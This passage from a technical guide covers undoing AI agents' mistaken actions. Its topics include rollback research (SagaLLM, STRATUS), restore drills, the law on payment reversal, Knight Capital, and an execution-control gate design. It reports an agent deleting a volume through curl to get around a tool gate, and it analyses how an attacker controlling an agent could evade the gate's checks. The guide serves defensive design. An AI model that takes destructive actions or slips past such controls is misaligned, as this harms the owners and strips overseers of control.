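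A service that relies on others would combine their conditions. Suppose the shop's order service books a courier that accepts cancellations for two hours and a warehouse that accepts them for 30 minutes. The order service would report a deadline of 30 minutes, because after that it could no longer undo the whole order. If Railway replied this way, an agent that deletes a volume would learn at once that someone has 48 hours to restore it. Gyawali and colleagues have only sketched this design, and it requires providers to do extra work for each call.

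The shop can get part of the benefit by itself. A PwC adviser quoted by IT Brew recommends leaving critical changes to fixed scripts, which an agent may start but not rewrite. Each script would write an "undo file" containing the original state or the exact operation that restores it. Before changing 200 prices, the shop's script would save each product's number, old price and new price. Those records would be enough for the conditional updates described above.

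### What tests of agents with undo found

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to groups of agents that plan a task together. In its travel example, each booking has a matching cancellation, subject to the airline's fees or the hotel's policy. The system also records which bookings depend on others. If the flight fails, the system can cancel the hotel and train bookings that depended on that flight and replan only that part of the trip.

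Chang and Geng's March 2025 experiments were narrower, testing how four language models revised their plans for a family dinner and a wedding after a delay. Some models' new plans contradicted what had already happened. In the wedding puzzle, a driver called Pat had reached the airport by 12:40, but when a traffic alert arrived at 13:00, DeepSeek R1 wrote a new plan in which Pat set off for the airport at 13:00. OpenAI's o1 produced a workable but cautious plan.

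SagaLLM keeps a permanent log of completed actions outside the model. The puzzle results support that part of the design, because an agent that misremembers what it did can't reliably undo it. But no agent made or cancelled a real booking, so the results provide little evidence about whether the compensating actions work. The models tested are also well behind current ones.

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested undo more directly, with agents that repair faults in cloud systems. STRATUS blocks any action that cannot be undone, or replaces it with one that can. For example, if an agent tries to delete a file, STRATUS moves the file to a backup volume instead.

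Before each attempted repair, STRATUS saves the state of the system and calculates a severity score, a weighted sum of the numbers of alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines. An agent may then run up to 20 commands. If the score is higher afterwards than before, a separate undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the latest. Otherwise, the changes stay. In one of the paper's illustrations, a repair with a faulty program raises the score from 15 to 24 and then 30, so STRATUS undoes the repair and the score returns to 15. In another, the score rises from 12 to 18 before falling to 9, so the repair stays.

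The researchers compared three versions of STRATUS on 13 simulated faults, all using OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Version | Faults repaired | Average time per fault | Average cost per fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| Further attempts without undoing the last one | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| Further attempts after undoing the last one | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |

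Retrying barely helped unless the agent first undid the changes from its failed attempt. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only 13 faults, but the difference between three repairs and nine is large. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so current models may need fewer attempts and gain less from undoing them.

STRATUS repaired half of the faults in a second set of 18. Chen and colleagues found that in eight cases it had benefited from the test's design, because restarting the affected program made the artificial fault disappear. They accept that restarting may not fix real faults.

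STRATUS claims that a failed repair will never leave the system worse than before, but this depends on several assumptions. The undo must restore the earlier state exactly, which the researchers say is still difficult for data inside applications and for effects on outside systems. The score must also capture the harm. A mistaken refund doesn't trigger an alert or break a machine, so STRATUS would keep it. In the second illustration, customers of a live service could have noticed the disruption while the score stood at 18, even if the repair later succeeded.

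Evidence from real use is scarce. The review *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) lists STRATUS's rollback among the recommended practices for agent applications, but reports that support for those practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems. It found only one study of agent applications in production.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions. Only 27 offered any way to roll back decisions based on that information, and none reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it took. Some of the 27 only correct an agent's stored facts, while others compensate for half-finished tasks or reverse outside effects such as payments, so fewer than 27 can reverse a payment. The survey doesn't cover every relevant work, but Ding and colleagues searched specifically for rollback,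 so their method probably doesn't explain the shortage.

### An undo needs approval and a known outcome

Cancelling a 480-euro refund takes money away from someone who may be counting on it. Restoring an old list of staff permissions may give a dismissed employee access again. The shop should check both reversals as carefully as the original actions.

*Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) describes a system that limits and checks what agents can do when they repair online services. An agent can choose from only seven kinds of recovery action. Before an action runs, a separate program checks which services it would affect, what kind of change it would make and whether it conflicts with other work. If the program rejects the plan, it reports which rule the plan broke, and the agent can try again up to three times. A second agent then reviews the accepted plan. According to the paper, safety comes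 from the limited choice of actions and the checks, so the design doesn't require trust in the agent that proposes the repair.

Approval takes time, though, and the reversal window may close before the manager responds. For predictable mistakes, the shop can get approval for the undo in advance. When approving a refund of 480 euros, the manager might also approve cancelling it if the warehouse reports within ten minutes that the parcel was empty. Both approvals would go in the same signed record, which should specify the exact refund and when the permission to cancel it expires. Since Stripe allows cancellation only through its dashboard, someone must also be available to cancel the refund there.

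Before compensating for an action, the shop must also find out whether the action took effect. Suppose the shop mistakenly requests a refund of 480 euros through Stripe, receives no reply, and assumes that the money went out. It asks the customer to pay the money back, and she does. If Stripe never issued the refund, the attempted correction has cost her 480 euros.

The reply to a compensation can also be lost, so the shop should record the compensation, look it up and repeat it with the same precautions as the original refund. If the cancellation turns out to be the mistake, the shop should treat the correction as a new refund.

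### A restore drill

The shop can test whether its undo works by deliberately making a wrong price change and then undoing it.

1. Copy the shop's database to a test system that can't send real emails or payments. Write down what a correct recovery should look like.
2. Have the agent set the wrong price on 50 products, using its normal tools.
3. Have a colleague add 20 orders, correct the descriptions of five other products, and change the price of two of the 50 products again.
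4. Ask the person who would be on duty to undo the agent's changes. They should use only the written instructions and their usual access, without help from the provider or from whoever designed the drill.
5. Compare the result with the list from step 1.

The drill passes only if it meets all of these criteria.

| Check | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|
| The mistake is gone | 48 prices have their exact earlier values |
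| Later work is still there | All 20 orders and all five corrected descriptions remain |
| Conflicts go to a person | The two prices that the colleague changed again are untouched and appear on a list for review |
| There was enough time | Discovery and recovery together fit within the reversal window |
| Nothing else happened | The test system shows no attempt to send an email or repeat a payment |
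| The records are complete | The log shows the agent's change, the approval to undo it and the result as separate entries |

When planning around the time limit, the shop should assume it will discover the mistake late. With a daily review, a deleted volume may already be 24 hours into Railway's 48-hour hold when the shop notices, leaving 24 hours to recover it.

A second drill should start with the whole volume gone, including any backups stored on it, as happened at PocketOS. The person on duty then has to find another copy and restore it. This drill also shows how old the newest usable copy is, and so how many orders the shop would lose.

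Compensations need their own test, because no snapshot covers them. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) recommends testing them on many generated cases before use, checking rules such as "no money or stock may appear or vanish". For the three-step refund, the shop can use test accounts and make each step fail in turn, once with a clear error and once with no reply, which gives six cases. Each case should end with the amount refunded, the order's status and the last email to the customer in agreement, or with the software having passed the case to a person.

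If an action fails its drill, the shop should stop treating it as restorable and have the agent ask before each use until the action passes a later drill.

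## Use refund, cancellation and dispute rules where software cannot undo

Once Stripe stops accepting a cancellation, the shop has no command to reverse a mistaken refund. A bank, card network, exchange or court may still reverse a payment, each on its own grounds and within its own time limit. They refuse many reversals, usually because other people have already relied on the payment.

### A card payment from approval to dispute

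The window for reversing the customer's original purchase changes as the card payment moves through its stages. The times below are typical and vary by card network and contract.

1. **Authorisation.** The bank that issued the customer's card approves 480 euros and sets the sum aside. No money has moved, and the shop can cancel by itself. If it does nothing, the hold lapses, often after about a week.
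2. **Capture.** The shop claims the money, for example when it ships the item. Many online shops capture at the same moment as they authorise, which removes the first window.
3. **Settlement.** The card network works out what the banks owe one another, and the money reaches the shop's payment company, usually within a few days. The shop can now return the money only by making a refund.
4. **Dispute.** The customer can ask her bank to take the money back, on grounds such as fraud or an item that never arrived. She often has 120 days. Her bank decides first, the shop can send evidence, and the card network rules if the two sides still disagree.

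A successful dispute is a compensation because it leaves the original settlement in place and returns the money in a second payment. Only the cardholder can start a dispute. If the shop's agent refunds the wrong person, the shop has no equivalent procedure and must ask for the money back or sue for it.

Disputes also protect people whose own agents buy things, but mainly against fraud. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026) quotes payments lawyer Judie Rinearson as saying that legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card regulations. A customer who gave her agent the card and got the wrong flight has a weaker case, because US law doesn't treat a purchase as unauthorised if the cardholder gave the buyer authority to use the card. Lawmakers wrote that rule with human buyers in mind.

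### Bank transfers and blockchain payments

A bank transfer has a much shorter window than a card payment, and a blockchain payment has almost none.

| Payment | When the payer can cancel alone | Who decides after that |
|---|---|---|
| Card purchase | The payer can't; the shop can cancel until capture | The customer's bank, then the card network |
| EU bank transfer for today | Until the payer's bank receives the order | The banks, usually with the recipient's consent |
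| EU bank transfer for a later date | Until the end of the business day before | The same |
| US wire transfer | Until the payer's bank accepts the order | The banks involved, on limited grounds |
| Blockchain payment | Until the network processes it, and then only by replacing it | The recipient, who can choose to send the money back |

An Ethereum transaction takes about 15 minutes to become immutable, but the sender can't withdraw it during that time. The companies behind some digital currencies can freeze an account, and in 2016 most of Ethereum's operators agreed to change the ledger to return funds taken from an investment scheme called The DAO, but a sender can't count on either kind of intervention.

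EUbusiness' *Settlement in Seconds, Risk in Real Time* (2026) points out that an instant bank transfer that arrives within ten seconds on a Sunday can't be recalled on Monday, so any check that relied on a delay in settlement stops working. A shop that reviews its agent's transfers each morning needs to review them before they are sent instead.

### When the law makes a payment final

The EU's Settlement Finality Directive of 1998 keeps transfers already in a payment system binding when the bank that sent them fails. If a bank sends a transfer into the system at 14:00 and a court opens insolvency proceedings against the bank at 15:00, the transfer still binds everyone, including the official who takes over the bank. Each system's rules set when an order enters it and when the order becomes irrevocable. The directive covers only systems that a member state has designated. It doesn't settle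 who should end up with the money, so someone who paid because of fraud or a technical error can still claim it back, as long as the claim doesn't unwind the transfer inside the system.

Under Article 80 of the European Union's second Payment Services Directive, *Irrevocability of a payment order* (2015), ordinary customers can't revoke a payment order once their own bank has received it, with some exceptions. One exception covers payments scheduled for a later day, so an agent can give the shop time to cancel by scheduling transfers ahead. If the agent orders a transfer on Monday for payment on Wednesday, the shop can revoke it until the end of Tuesday. Because the shop is a business, its contract with the bank may replace these rules, so it should read the contract first.

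The directive gives a payer up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment. A payment an agent makes by mistake probably doesn't count as unauthorised if the shop gave the agent its credentials and the bank received a valid order. If the agent gets the account number wrong, the bank only has to make reasonable efforts to recover the money.

The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that the European Parliament plans to vote around 14 December on a replacement for these rules, and that most of the new rules won't apply until late 2028 or 2029. They would require a bank to refund consumers tricked by a fraudster posing as that bank, but this wouldn't help a business whose agent had paid the wrong supplier by mistake.

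Section 4A-211 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted, covers cancelling and amending US wire transfers. In New York's version (New York State Senate, *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order*), the sender has less power to cancel a payment order as it moves from bank to bank.

- Before the sender's bank accepts the order, the sender can cancel alone if the notice arrives in time for the bank to act on it.
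- After that bank has passed the order on, it has to agree to the cancellation and also cancel the order it sent to the next bank.
- After the recipient's bank has accepted, cancellation is possible only if the order was unauthorised, a duplicate, for the wrong recipient or for too much. Even then the recipient's bank can refuse, unless the transfer system's rules say otherwise.

Suppose the shop owes a US supplier 480 dollars and its agent wires 4,800. Because the payment order was for too much, the supplier's bank may agree to cancel it and recover the money from the supplier. But the supplier can probably keep the 480 dollars it was owed, and the shop would have to reimburse the banks for that amount. The shop would normally also pay the banks' losses and legal fees, whether or not the cancellation worked. If the agent had paid a valid invoice a month early, none of the four cases would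 apply. The section also doesn't cover card payments or most consumer transfers, which have their own rules.

An attempt to fix a failed transfer can cause a second payment. BankersOnline's *Phil & Kathy's Inc. v. Safra National Bank of New York* describes a company that ordered a payment to a name the receiving bank couldn't match to a customer, so the bank didn't accept it. The company then sent a new order with the right name, and the bank paid it. Meanwhile, the company's own bank had the first order amended, and the receiving bank paid that too. The recipient got $3 million instead of $1.5 million. The company sued the receiving bank for the difference and lost at trial and on appeal. A bank can still pay an order it hasn't yet accepted, so the shop should cancel the first order and get confirmation before it sends another.

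### Why others get to rely on a payment

The drafters' commentary, reprinted in the South Carolina Senate's *Journal of the Senate* (1995), explains why the rules become stricter at each step. When the recipient's bank accepts an order, it becomes liable to pay the recipient, which settles the sender's debt. A sender who could cancel after that would shift the loss to a bank that had followed the sender's instructions.

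The recipient may also have acted on the payment. If the shop pays a courier and the courier hands over a parcel, reversing the payment leaves the courier without the parcel or the money. The more people who act on a transfer, the harder it is to undo, so a rule may allow easy cancellation in the first minute but not an hour later.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The brokerage Knight Capital lost more than 460 million dollars because of this principle and a faulty program. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US securities regulator, gives the fullest account. Knight's program, which did not involve a language model, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market.

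In late July, Knight installed new code on only seven of the program's eight servers because a technician missed one. The eighth server still had old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a marker in the new orders switched it on. The old code used to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares. It no longer did, because Knight had moved the function that counted the shares in 2005 and hadn't retested the old code afterward.

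Knight's server turned 212 customer orders into millions of market orders in about 45 minutes, producing 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost an average of about $10 million for each minute the fault ran.

Knight had chances to prevent or limit the failure. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old code, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code there too. Knight had checks earlier in the orders' path, but none that compared the orders leaving the program with those that had entered it. An SEC rule already required a check just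 before orders reached the market, and Knight paid $12 million to settle charges that it had violated the rule (SEC, 2013).

US exchanges can cancel "clearly erroneous" trades, and Knight wanted them to cancel many. The New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 140 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, according to City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*. Even in those six, it cancelled only trades beyond a set price. Wizzard Software, for example, had closed at 3.50 dollars the day before and reached 14.76. Its limit was 4.68 dollars, according to Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Trading Malfunction Spooks Trading on New York Stock Exchange*, so a trade at 4.60 stood.

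Knight's trades were harder to cancel because its error affected so many stocks. For an error in a single stock, an exchange could cancel trades that reached a threshold of 3% to 10% away from the normal price, depending on the share's price. For an event involving 20 or more stocks, the threshold was 30%. FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, the current rule of the brokers' self-regulatory body, keeps the 30% threshold because so many trades may be affected that "immediate finality is necessary" for an orderly market. The SEC found that in 37 stocks the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. The single-stock thresholds might have allowed exchanges to cancel many of those trades.

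On the day of the sudden market crash in May 2010, the exchanges chose a 60% threshold for cancelling trades. The Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; BATS Exchange, Inc.; NASDAQ OMX BX, Inc* (2010) says this choice caused further uncertainty and confusion. Later rules fixed the thresholds in advance, leaving the exchanges little discretion.

Knight's chief executive, Tom Joyce, thought the result too harsh and told a conference that a big mistake by a few people was no reason to put a firm at risk, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital CEO expects new rules to avoid trading glitches* (2012). The SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, replied in effect that there was no good reason to "socialize the losses", as quoted in Financial Planning's *Schapiro*. Schapiro's position seems stronger, since Knight, unlike the investors it traded with, could have prevented the error.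 Joyce had a point, in that some traders got better prices than they would have without the fault, but many had since used the money. An investor who sold shares to Knight at 9:40 and bought others at 9:50 would, after a cancellation, have owned both sets of shares and owed money for the second purchase.

The current rules rely less on cancellation. During normal hours, price bands prevent most trades at extreme prices, and FINRA can review only a few kinds of trade afterwards. When it reviews a trade, an officer should generally act within 30 minutes.

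### Mistakes made when dealing with an agent

Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law in force in nearly every US state, lets people cancel some transactions they make by mistake with an automated system. Suppose a customer means to order one lamp but types 10, and the shop's agent accepts the order without showing a confirmation or offering a way to correct it. She can cancel the order if, on learning of the error, she promptly tells the shop, follows reasonable instructions for returning the lamps, and hasn't used or benefited from them. The shop can't remove this right in its terms, but it can avoid the problem by having its agent show her the order and ask her to confirm it.

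The right belongs to the human customer and covers only her own error. If the shop's agent refunds 4,800 dollars instead of the 480 due, the mistake is the shop's, so the shop must rely on its contract or the general law of mistake. A customer whose own agent ordered the ten lamps is probably in the same position, because no individual made the error. The section also doesn't help someone who has already read a purchased report, since she can't give back what she learned.

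Another part of section 10 covers transmission errors between any two parties, including two agents. If both sides have agreed on a check that would catch a changed number and only one side uses it, that side can avoid the effect of the error. This rule might apply to a shop and a supplier that agreed to compare digests of their orders.

### The power to override under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them properly. As far as appropriate, overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to stop the system safely.

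The article applies only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or judge whether a person can borrow. An agent that refunds customers and deletes storage volumes would not normally count as high-risk. The 2024 text set a starting date of 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and lending, and August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so a company should check the amended text before relying on either date.

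Reversing an output does not necessarily reverse its effect. If a system rejects a loan application on Monday and an overseer approves it on Friday, the applicant may already have lost the house. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum reversal window, require that every action be undoable, or give the applicant a right to have the decision reversed.

### Disputes in the new agent-payment schemes

Most schemes that let agents pay leave disputes to existing institutions. For example, AP2's signed mandates can help prove what a customer approved, but they don't determine who gets the money back. A comparison published by the Legal Context Protocol finds the same gap in the shopping protocols ACP and UCP and in Visa's and Mastercard's agent schemes. The comparison isn't neutral, because the project behind it exists to fill that gap. The card schemes can still use their networks' ordinary dispute procedures.

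The American Arbitration Association and the technology company Integra Ledger launched the Legal Context Protocol in June 2026, with Google and IBM among the contributors. The association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* explains that before an agent buys something, it fetches the seller's terms and checks that their digest matches the one quoted for the sale. The digest is then recorded with the payment, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. If the seller later claims that its terms allowed no returns, the customer can check whether the digest of her own copy matches the recorded one.

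This is evidence of which terms applied. The association says the protocol doesn't block or delay a payment or make an agreement enforceable. It also can't show that the agent understood the terms or that its owner would have accepted them.

The Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4* describes advisory fields where a seller can name the dispute procedure, the governing jurisdiction and a contact, and give an address where software can start a return. An early draft from March, *Agent Legal Context*, also described automatic rulings on small disputes, with an example limit of $1,000, and a human process for larger ones.

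IETF's *ADRP* (2026), an Internet-Draft from September, would add a signed agreement to arbitrate to AP2's mandates. Software would settle disputes about the cryptographic evidence, such as whether a signature is valid, and arbitrators would hear disputes about what the customer meant. A ruling would leave the original record unchanged and add a new entry that takes precedence when someone checks the transaction.

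For a 480-euro purchase, arbitration could easily cost more than the money at stake. The Legal Context Protocol suggests two alternatives for use before the seller is paid. A trusted third party can check that the seller delivered what it promised, or hold the money in escrow until the seller does. Escrow suits larger sums because someone has to run it and the seller waits longer for the money, but it gives the buyer time to reverse the payment even when the payment method doesn't.

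## Build an execution-control layer

Disputes and courts can recover some of the money after a mistaken refund, but it is cheaper to stop the refund before it goes out. The shop has already built the parts for this, including a signed approval, a digest, a gate and a log. It would need them again for deletions and emails, and each new version could have its own faults. An execution-control layer is a mechanism, shared across applications, that releases an action only if that specific action has been authorised. Das's September 2026 draft, *The Missing Protocol Layer for the Agentic Internet*, describes one in enough detail to follow a refund through it.

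### The five parts

- A Candidate Act is a proposed action written down as a record, such as a refund of 480 euros on a particular payment.
- The Non-Effective State is the condition of that proposal before release. Software can queue it, simulate it or check it, but cannot yet use whatever would carry it out, such as the connection to Stripe.
- The Protected Enforcement Domain decides whether to permit the action. It runs where the agent can't alter it, for example in a secure chip or in isolated software with its own keys.
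- The Execution Handle is the permission that results. It covers one action at one gate for a short time.
- The Finality Sink is the gate itself, the component that checks the handle and releases the action.

The design separates the ability to prepare an action from the authority to carry it out. Das assumes that an attacker may control the agent and the whole computer it runs on. The attacker can then propose any action, but shouldn't be able to produce a valid handle for it.

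### The refund from proposal to release

Das (2026), in *A Signed Instruction Is Not Settlement*, adds the fields that payments need. The shop's refund could become the following record.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Type of action | Card refund |
| Requested by | The refund agent |
| Amount and currency | 480.00 EUR |
| Payee | The card that made the original payment |
| Purpose | Returned item 2093 |
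| Policy epoch (version number of the shop's rules) | 12 |
| Revocation epoch (version number of the list of withdrawn permissions) | 4 |
| Nonce | A random number used only once |
| Gate | The shop's program that sends requests to Stripe |
| Expiry | A few seconds after the shop issues the permission |

The refund then goes through six steps.

1. The agent's model writes a tool call, and the shop's software turns it into the record and computes its digest. The software has to wait until the call is complete, because models produce text piece by piece and "480" may be the start of "4800". Das (2026), in *tool_use Is Not invoke()*, includes this rule for tool calls. If the model requests a refund and an email together, each gets its own record, and permission for one doesn't cover the other.
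2. The protected domain checks whether this agent may issue refunds, whether the purpose and payee are allowed, and whether the amount is within the agent's limit. It also checks that the proposal is recent, that it uses the current rules and that nobody has suspended the agent. Since 480 euros is above the 277-euro limit worked out earlier, it looks for the manager's approval as well.
3. If everything passes, the domain saves a signed record of its decision. If the save fails, it issues no permission.
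4. The domain issues the handle, which contains the digest, the agent, the payee, the gate, both version numbers, the nonce and the expiry time.
5. The gate builds its own record from the request that is about to leave, and compares the digests. It then checks that the handle is for this gate, hasn't expired and hasn't been used, that both version numbers match its own, and that the decision record has a valid signature. It takes its own identity from its own settings, so the agent can't make it pose as a different gate.
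6. The gate marks the handle as used and sends the refund.

If any check fails, the software does not send the refund. It must then return an error to the model, which might otherwise treat the lack of a response as success.

Das puts the gate for a card refund in the program that sends requests to the payment company, or at the payment company itself if it agrees to check handles. The gate for tool calls goes in the MCP client, the part of the agent's software that contacts every tool server, so one gate covers them all. A gate in the MCP client alone would have missed the PocketOS deletion, because the agent sent it with curl. Das requires both gates when a payment begins as a tool call, partly because a bug in the payment tool could change the amount after the MCP client's check.

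### Slow decisions and fast checks

Das calls steps 2 to 4 the cold path and steps 5 and 6 the hot path. The cold path can include a risk assessment, a manager's decision or a check of the payee, and can take as long as it needs. The hot path contains only fixed checks on data the gate already has, so it never waits for a person, a language model or a remote policy service.

The shop can also make some decisions before the agent proposes anything, for example by approving all refunds of up to 277 euros to the original card until midnight. Software can then check a 150-euro refund against those limits locally. Each refund still needs its own digest and uses up its own permission, so the advance approval only saves time on the decision. A 480-euro refund goes to the manager. The shop should request the handle after the manager answers, because handles in Das's reference program last at most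 five seconds by default.

To show that the fast checks could fit into existing systems, Das gives rough time budgets. These are illustrations, not measurements.

| Action | Time available for release |
|---|---|
| An agent's tool call | 1 to 50 milliseconds |
| An action in a 5G or 6G network gateway | Under 1 to 10 milliseconds |
| Release of a card payment | About 100 to 300 milliseconds |
| A command to an industrial machine | Under 10 milliseconds |
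| A command to a satellite | Seconds |

Das measured the reference program, which is written in Python. Over 3,000 runs, the gate's checks took an average of 0.22 milliseconds, and the whole sequence from decision to simulated effect took 1.11 milliseconds. The runs did not include secure hardware, calls to a real payment company or a human approver. But even if a real system took 100 times as long, it would add only about a tenth of a second to a refund that takes days to arrive, so the manager's time matters more to the shop than this delay.

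### What the layer depends on

Suppose an attacker controls the refund agent and wants to send 4,800 euros to their own card. Each of the layer's requirements blocks one way of doing this, but each still has a weakness.

The simplest attack is to bypass the gate, so only the gate should hold the Stripe credential. Das considers a deployment incomplete if a direct network connection or a spare database password provides a way around it. The owner may still overlook such a path.

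Next, the attacker could try to get approval for one request and send another. The digest check prevents this only if both sides serialise the details identically, which is difficult for text as well as amounts. The "é" in a payee's name can be stored as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent, and the two look the same on screen but give different digests. Das's program converts both to one form, and versions in two other programming languages check that they get the same results. The remaining weakness is that the check can't detect a change to a field that the record leaves out. If the digest covers the amount but not the payee, an attacker could redirect a refund to another card and the digests would still match.

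An attacker who can read the signing key can skip the checks and write a permission, so the key must be out of reach of the agent and of everything the agent can change. If someone steals the key, the gate can't distinguish forged permissions from real ones. If the theft happens at 09:00 and the shop withdraws the key at 11:00, the layer can't take back the refunds sent in those two hours.

If handles weren't single-use, the attacker could copy a valid one and repeat a genuine refund. In Das's tests, up to 64 processes tried to use the same handle at once, and only one succeeded. But the processes all shared one list of used handles. Two gates with separate lists could each accept the handle once, and a gate restored from an old backup could accept it again. A thief might also use a stolen handle before its owner does, so in the program's strictest mode, whoever presents a handle must prove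 they hold a separate key.

The gate also needs current revocation data, or a suspended agent can keep using the permissions it already has. Suppose the gate updates its revocation list every five minutes and the agent issues 1,000 refunds evenly over a day. If someone suspends the agent just after an update, three or four more refunds could go out, provided their handles last that long. A gate that loses its network connection could keep an old list for much longer. For large refunds, the gate could look up the list each time, though this makes the gate slower and dependent on another system.

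Finally, the gate must block an action when it can't complete a check. Otherwise the attacker could disable the policy service and send anything. But a fault in the layer then stops every refund, including correct ones, and staff with a growing queue may be tempted to switch the checks off. Das recommends that anyone who weakens the gate need explicit authorisation and leave a record, but accepts that this depends on discipline rather than cryptography.

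### When marking and sending can't be one step

In Das's pseudocode, the gate marks the handle as used and releases the action in a single atomic block, so either both happen or neither does. This works if both changes are in the same transactional system. For example, if the shop gives the customer 480 euros of store credit instead of a card refund, the list of used handles and the customer's balance can be in one database, and a single transaction can change both.

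With a card refund, the list is in the shop's database and the money moves at Stripe, so no single transaction covers both, and two-phase commit isn't available either. The shop has to either update the list first or issue the refund first, and a crash can happen between the two steps.

| Order | State after a crash in between | What happens if the software retries |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the handle as used, then send | Handle used, no refund | The gate refuses, and the customer gets nothing |
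| Send, then mark the handle as used | Refund issued, handle apparently unused | The gate accepts, and the customer gets 960 euros |

Das's reference program marks the handle as used before acting, and Das acknowledges that a crash can therefore use up the permission without any effect. This order is usually better for refunds. A customer who gets nothing will probably complain, and the shop can still pay her, while a customer who gets 960 euros instead of 480 may not return the extra money. For a command that stops a dangerous machine, the designer should have the program act first and mark the handle afterwards, since stopping the machine twice does no harm.

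The payment draft refines the first ordering. The gate writes "used, pending", sends the payment, and then writes "posted". After a crash, the software reads this entry instead of sending again, which avoids a duplicate payment. But "pending" doesn't show whether the request left before the crash, so the shop has to check the outcome with Stripe.

Das also suggests using the handle's ID as an idempotency key at the provider, so that Stripe would enforce the single use. But Das's draft on tool calls forbids a second call once the permission is used and allows only a new action or a lookup of the first result, so repeating a request with that key conflicts with the draft. The shop could resolve the conflict by treating an identical request with the same key as part of the first attempt, with the same precautions as for any other retry.

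An earlier gap lies between the last check and the release, when the facts can change, as with any held action. Fernandez (2026), in *Atomic Decision Boundaries*, proves that if a system checks and acts in separate steps, and outside changes can occur between them, it can't guarantee that the action is still allowed when it runs. Better rules don't help, because the check runs before the change happens.

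The same applies when a person approves the action later. Their approval has to trigger a new check, and that check and the action must again form one step. Fernandez's result applies only to systems that can't block outside changes. A system that can lock the relevant data counts as atomic. The shop can therefore use a single transaction to lock the order in its own database, confirm that no refund exists and mark one as in progress, so that two agents can never both pass the check. The shop can't lock Stripe's dashboard, though, so a colleague could still issue a refund there between the check and the agent's refund.

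### What the draft lacks for undoing an action

Das's sequence ends when the action takes effect and its status becomes "effective". No later status records that someone has cancelled the action or that it can no longer be cancelled. The record has no fields for how long the action can be reversed, who can reverse it or which command they need, and no step saves the state before the action. Revocation in the draft only withdraws permissions before use, so it can't undo a refund that has already been sent. In the payment draft, Das describes reversal after payment as "a business process, not a protocol rollback".

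That description is accurate for most payments, but the omission matters because the layer can't detect a bad decision that someone has properly approved. If the manager approves a refund to the wrong customer, every digest will match and the gate will release it.

The shop could send the cancellation through the layer as a new Candidate Act, but nothing would connect it to the original refund. The gate couldn't check whether that refund exists, whether someone has already cancelled it or whether the amounts match.

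The rule of refusing when a check fails can block corrections as well as attacks. Suppose the agent deletes the wrong volume at 18:00 on Friday and the layer breaks down an hour later. If restoring the volume also requires a handle, and nobody repairs the layer until 09:00 on Monday, the volume will have been gone for 63 hours and Railway's 48-hour hold will have expired.

A version that supported reversal would need at least these additions.

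- The record of each action would include the reversal deadline, the person or program that can reverse it, and the command or interface they need.
- The protected domain would refuse a handle for a restorable action until the software had saved the earlier state.
- A reversal would refer to the original action, and the gate would check that it matched and that nobody had already carried it out.
- The log would have separate statuses for indeterminate, reversed and final.
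- A named person could make corrections during an outage by a separate route, which could restore or cancel but not start anything new.

### Three other designs

Other designs put the control in different places. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a gate that checks each action against rules and the current state of the system. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) also takes the agent's recent behaviour into account. *The Agent Action Control Manifest* (Schrock, 2026) proposes that a service publish a file listing the evidence it requires.

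| | Das's draft | Faramesh | Agent Control Protocol | Action manifest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Whether this exact action has a current permission | The action, the rules and the current state | The agent's identity, its permissions and a risk score based partly on its history | Nothing; the service itself must check |
| Where it sits | In front of the component that releases the action | Between the agent and its tools, as part of the agent's program, a separate program or a hosted service | In front of a tool or service, including another organisation's | At a fixed address on the service's website |
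| What the author measured | Speed and correctness of a reference program | Speed, duplicates and attempts to bypass the gate | Speed and the effect of using history | Nothing |

Faramesh converts each tool call to a standard form, so that "deploy to prod" and "release to production" count as the same action. It then permits the action, refuses it or defers it to a person. If the person approves, Faramesh adds the approval to the current state and evaluates the action again, so it can detect anything that changed during the wait. The conversion lets one rule cover many wordings. In one of Fatmi's examples, it removes a space from the end of an email. If it removed a difference that mattered, however, one approval would cover two different actions.

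On a single Apple M1 machine, Faramesh made half of its decisions within 2.24 milliseconds and 95% within 9.61. Fatmi also sent a million copies of one request through 64 parallel workers, and the action never ran twice. Faramesh prevents repeats by marking the action's hash as used. Like an idempotency key computed from the request, this would also block a legitimate second refund of the same amount unless the record includes the item number or a rule allows repeats.

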